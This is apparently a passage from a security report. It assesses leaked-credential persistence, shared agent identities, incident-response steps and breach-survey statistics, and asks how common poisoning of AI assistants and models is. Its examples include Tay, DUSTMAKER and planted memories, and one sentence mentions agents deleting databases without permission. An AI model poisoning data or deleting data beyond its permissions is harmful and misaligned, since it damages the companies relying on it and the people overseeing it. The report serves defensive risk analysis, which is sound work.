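Most companies are far from using credentials that expire within an hour. GitGuardian's retest found that 64% of the leaked secrets from 2022 still worked, as did 66% of those from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. Owners who revoke a leaked key therefore tend to do it early or not at all. The 2022 figure had been almost 70% a year earlier, so fewer than one in ten of the keys that still worked then stopped working during the year. At that rate, half of the remaining keys would still work in about 2033.

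For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months. The researchers then warned the owners. Within two weeks, the number of keys exposed on the sites fell by half, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. Many owners apparently thought deleting a key from the page was enough.

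Some of these keys could do a lot of damage. Demir and colleagues found 119 working GitHub tokens, which gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token alone gave access to 3,496. A developer of software for radio transmitters used in drones and toys first told the researchers that an exposed token could only read public code, but then checked and found that it had full access.

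Agents also commonly share credentials. In Baron's survey, which let respondents choose several answers, 43% said their agents used shared service accounts, 36% said agents had their own identities, and 31% said agents worked under a person's identity. A third did not know how often their agents' credentials changed. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

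VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* reports a higher figure: 69% of the 107 companies surveyed in June 2026 had some agents sharing credentials. Of the companies with shared credentials, 63.5% had experienced a security incident or near miss involving an agent, compared with 40.9% of companies where every agent had its own identity. This is the nearest thing to evidence that separate identities help, but it is weak. The second group contained only 22 companies, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about 46 percentage points. Companies with separate identities may also be more careful in other ways.

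### What to do after a theft

According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, only 32% of surveyed companies can automatically detect and stop an agent's unauthorised action within minutes, and 55% need hours and manual work. In Baron's survey, 49% of respondents said they would disable the agent's identity, and 7% had no clear way to revoke its access.

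The six agencies advise companies to prepare a response and test it, but they don't set out the steps. Past incidents suggest this order:

1. Revoke the credential at the service that issued it, along with any refresh tokens and open sessions. If someone may have misled the agent, stop the agent too. Some servers check only a token's signature and expiry date, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires.
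2. Save the logs and a copy of the affected machine before anyone wipes it. Thieves often delete their traces, as they did at Cloudflare.
3. List everything the credential could reach, and revoke any other secrets stored there.
4. Warn customers and suppliers whose secrets were in the stolen data, because they can't revoke a key they don't know is at risk.
5. Close the way in, then issue new credentials with narrower permissions. If the insurer does this in the opposite order, the thief can steal the replacements.
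6. Try the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work. LiteLLM's team listed its exposed master key for revocation in May 2026 but never revoked it.
7. Look for changes the thief made. At the insurer, that means comparing the claims manual, the training labels, the assistant's memory and the gateway's settings with copies from before the theft. Revoking a token doesn't undo the edits a thief made with it.

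## How common these attacks are

Published figures for credential theft range from 9% of cases to almost 90%, mostly because the people who compiled them asked different questions. There seems to be no reliable figure for data poisoning.

### Stolen credentials in the breach reports

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has the largest collection of cases, covering more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Its records come from Verizon's own investigators and almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Leaving aside employees' errors and misuse, attackers got in by abusing credentials in 13% of breaches, down from 22% a year earlier. They abused credentials at some stage in 39%.

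Part of the drop from 22% to 13% occurred because Verizon now counts pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker wins the victim's trust with an invented story, often by telephone. Without the separate category, the figure would have been 16%.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations the company carried out in 2025. Attackers used stolen credentials to get in in 9% of the cases where Mandiant could identify the entry method, down from 16% in 2024. The share was 16% in attacks on cloud systems.

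These figures depend heavily on how investigators classify each case. Suppose a caller persuades the insurer's help desk to reveal an administrator's password, then logs in with it. Mandiant would probably record this as voice phishing. Verizon would record pretexting as the way in, but also count the case in its 39%. Cloudflare's loss through Salesloft Drift fits Mandiant's definition of a third-party compromise, although the thieves used a stolen token.

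At the other extreme, Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, reports that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations. That category is much broader than stolen credentials, and could include cases where an intruder broke in through a software flaw and then found an account with too many permissions.

IBM (2026) paid the Ponemon Institute to study organisations that have had a breach. The 2026 report covers 602 of them, and FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that Ponemon interviewed more than 3,500 business and security leaders. The answers therefore reflect what those leaders knew and were willing to disclose.

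| Report | Who is counted | Who paid | Stolen credentials | Attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches | Verizon, with contributors' data | 13% as the way in, 39% at any stage | No separate count |
| Mandiant | Organisations whose attacks it investigated | Google | 9% as the way in, 16% in the cloud | Examples, but no count |
| IBM | 602 organisations that had a breach | IBM | No share in the headline findings | More than 20% of organisations |

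None of these percentages is the chance that a company will be attacked. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading them that way, because the data leaves out attacks that failed and breaches that nobody noticed or reported. The breach reports also don't give the share of companies like the insurer that have a breach each year. If that share were 2%, and 39% of those breaches involved credentials, as in the reports, the insurer's yearly risk of such a breach would be about 0.8%.

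Internet measurements count exposed keys whether or not a thief has used them. GitGuardian found 28.65 million newly leaked credentials, and Demir and colleagues found 1,748 working keys on websites. These counts show how much there is to steal, but not how many companies suffered a loss.

### Where poisoning would appear in the counts

Poisoning would be largely missing from Verizon's breach figures even if it were common, because Verizon counts an incident as a breach only when someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. If a thief changes the inspection limit in the insurer's claims manual and copies nothing, that is an incident but not a breach.

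A poisoned assistant might not be counted in the incident figures either. Verizon requires at least seven recorded details for most incidents that aren't confirmed breaches, and a company that has only noticed some odd claims decisions may not be able to supply them. If it were counted, the assistant would probably appear as a server, because the main target categories are servers, people, user devices, networks and media.

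IBM counts attacks on AI systems separately. More than 20% of the 602 organisations it studied reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (also 27%).

The headline findings of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) include no figure for how common poisoning is, although the study does distinguish some types of attack. It puts the average cost of model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, at $6 million. Even if the study gave a figure for poisoning, it would cover only organisations that had already had a breach, not companies in general.

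IBM's better-known AI figure is that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mainly for deepfake impersonation and malware. Those breaches cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* mistakenly gives $6 million as the average for all breaches.

The closest available figure to a poisoning rate comes from a survey of 750 IT leaders by the software company AvePoint. According to Enterprise DNA, 88.4% reported a breach related to an AI agent in the past year, and 49.6% of those affected cited manipulation by malicious or untrusted inputs, which is about 44% of all organisations surveyed. That category would include ordinary prompt injection, so the 44% is not a poisoning rate.

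Calculating a usable rate would require knowing how many companies had their data poisoned in a given period and how many could have. None of these sources gives both numbers, so the claim that no reliable figure exists seems correct.

### Documented cases

Without a rate, the alternative is to count known cases. Catalogues of AI attacks are poorly suited to this because they mix different kinds of event. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, for example, includes case studies of researchers' exercises as well as real incidents, so the number of case studies is not the number of victims.

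Another problem with databases that rely on news reports is that counting their entries can measure news coverage rather than incidents. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, summarises a report in which 32% of organisations had breaches involving APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate. According to a note on the entry, AI was involved only indirectly and the source described no specific AI incident.

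Most of the published poisoning cases, including the backdoored coding models and the planted documents in retrieval tests, were demonstrations by researchers and had no victims.

A handful of cases happened outside a laboratory:

- In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.
- Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter.
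- Thirty-one companies tried to plant favourable memories in AI assistants.
- Text from anti-AI tools reached Common Crawl, although nobody has shown that it damaged a model.
- The DUSTMAKER malware altered the workspaces of AI assistants.

Only Tay clearly produced harmful output that the public saw. Nobody seems to have documented a company that lost money because an attacker poisoned its language model or document index. This short list may omit cases that appear only in obscure sources or in investigations that companies keep private.

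### Rare or unnoticed

A low count could mean that poisoning is rare, perhaps because stolen keys bring in money faster, or that it often goes unnoticed.

Companies often learn of other kinds of attack from outsiders. In the Americas, half of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations first heard of the attack this way, and in 17% of all cases the outsider was the attacker, demanding payment. A fraudster who has changed the inspection limit has a strong reason to keep quiet, and there may be no stolen data for sale that the police or security companies could find.

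Intruders can also stay hidden for months. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings, gives a median of 122 days before discovery for both espionage cases and North Koreans who had obtained jobs under false identities, compared with 14 days for all cases. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect attacks on agents, and 44% had little or no confidence.

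This makes undetected poisoning plausible, but it isn't evidence that poisoning is happening, because the same argument could apply to almost any attack that leaves no trace.

Auditors could help settle the question by choosing companies at random, comparing their manuals, training labels and agent memories with protected older copies, and investigating every unexplained change. If they checked 300 companies and found no poisoning, the true share of poisoned companies would probably be below 1%, because at 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the auditors could recognise only half of all cases, the limit would rise to about 2%.

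Companies could also measure how many attacks they miss by planting harmless false records in test copies of their systems. If staff found 4 of 20 planted records, the detection rate would be 20%, and two real cases found in the same way would suggest about ten in total. Real attackers may hide their changes better than testers do, so the true number could be higher.

Attackers' own files are another source of evidence, and they don't depend on victims noticing anything. The files recovered from React2Keys and from the server that The DFIR Report examined document large-scale credential theft, and published accounts of them don't mention poisoning. This is slight evidence that poisoning is rare. But both operations were set up to collect credentials, so their files are weak evidence of what fraudsters or hostile states do.

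### The 88% figure

Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing AI agents, announced that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to an AI agent in the past twelve months. This widely repeated statistic makes attacks on agents look almost universal. The research company Opinion Matters conducted the survey for Gravitee in December 2025, polling 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK.

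The 88% is the share of firms that had or suspected an incident, and Gravitee's announcement doesn't separate the two groups. An incident also doesn't require an attacker, since Gravitee's examples include agents that acted on outdated information or deleted databases without permission. In March, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) dropped the word "suspected" from the headline claim and said that over 80% of firms in all major industries were reporting "AI-related security breaches and data leaks".

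A smaller survey shows how much combining confirmed incidents with other reports can raise the total. VentureBeat found that 54% of 107 companies had experienced a confirmed breach or a near miss involving an agent. No-Code IRL divides what appears to be the same 54% into 18% confirmed incidents and 36% near misses, although it credits the survey to Gravitee. If a third of Gravitee's 88% were also confirmed, the confirmed share would be about 29%. This is only an illustration, because a near miss is not the same as a suspected incident.

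Gravitee's 88% figure also depends on which companies it surveyed. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) surveyed 160 security and data leaders in August and September 2025, and 46% had not started using agents. A company without agents can't have an incident with one, so 88% could hardly apply to companies in general a few months later. It may apply to the kind of company Gravitee wanted to hear from, which is also the kind most likely to buy its product.

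Suppose 540 out of 1,000 companies use agents. Of these, 108 have had a confirmed incident, 162 only suspect one, and 270 report neither. The same facts can produce very different headlines:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Confirmed incidents among all 1,000 companies | 11% |
| Confirmed incidents among the 540 that use agents | 20% |
| Confirmed or suspected incidents among those 540 | 50% |
| The same, if affected companies are twice as likely to answer | 67% |

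VentureBeat's respondents chose to take part, so self-selection could have skewed its survey results. Gravitee used an outside polling company, which may have reduced this effect, but it is unclear how that company selected respondents.

Results from other surveys vary widely. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), produced with the identity security company Token Security, reports agent-related incidents at 65% of respondents' organisations. In Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), supported by the data protection company Rubrik, 98% had experienced a "disruptive" incident. These surveys show that companies often have trouble with agents, but not how often attackers caused it.

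### What to pay for first

People who consider poisoning an underestimated threat can fairly argue that the breach reports were not designed to find it. Experiments show that poisoning can require very little data, and access controls don't stop people who are authorized to contribute data. Companies that wait for a reliable count before looking for poisoning may never collect the evidence needed to produce one.

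The case for ordinary security starts with documented losses. Verizon found credential abuse in 39% of breaches, and many companies have yet to fix well-known weaknesses. In one set of cloud systems run by suppliers, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions. In another set of companies, 37% had a cloud administrator account without multifactor login. Based on IBM's figures, attacks on AI often seem to begin with similar weaknesses in the systems around the model.

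Access control also prevents some poisoning, but other basic measures, such as patching, need money too. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, more than twice the share for credentials. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited.

The documented losses justify paying for access control and software updates first, but some precautions against poisoning are cheap enough to take at the same time. Suppose the insurer could prevent a £200,000 loss by having a second person review every change to the claims manual, at £5,000 a year. The review would pay for itself if such an attack would otherwise succeed more than once in 40 years. The insurer can decide that the review is worthwhile without knowing the exact rate of attacks, but an expensive backdoor scanner would be much harder to justify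 without that figure.
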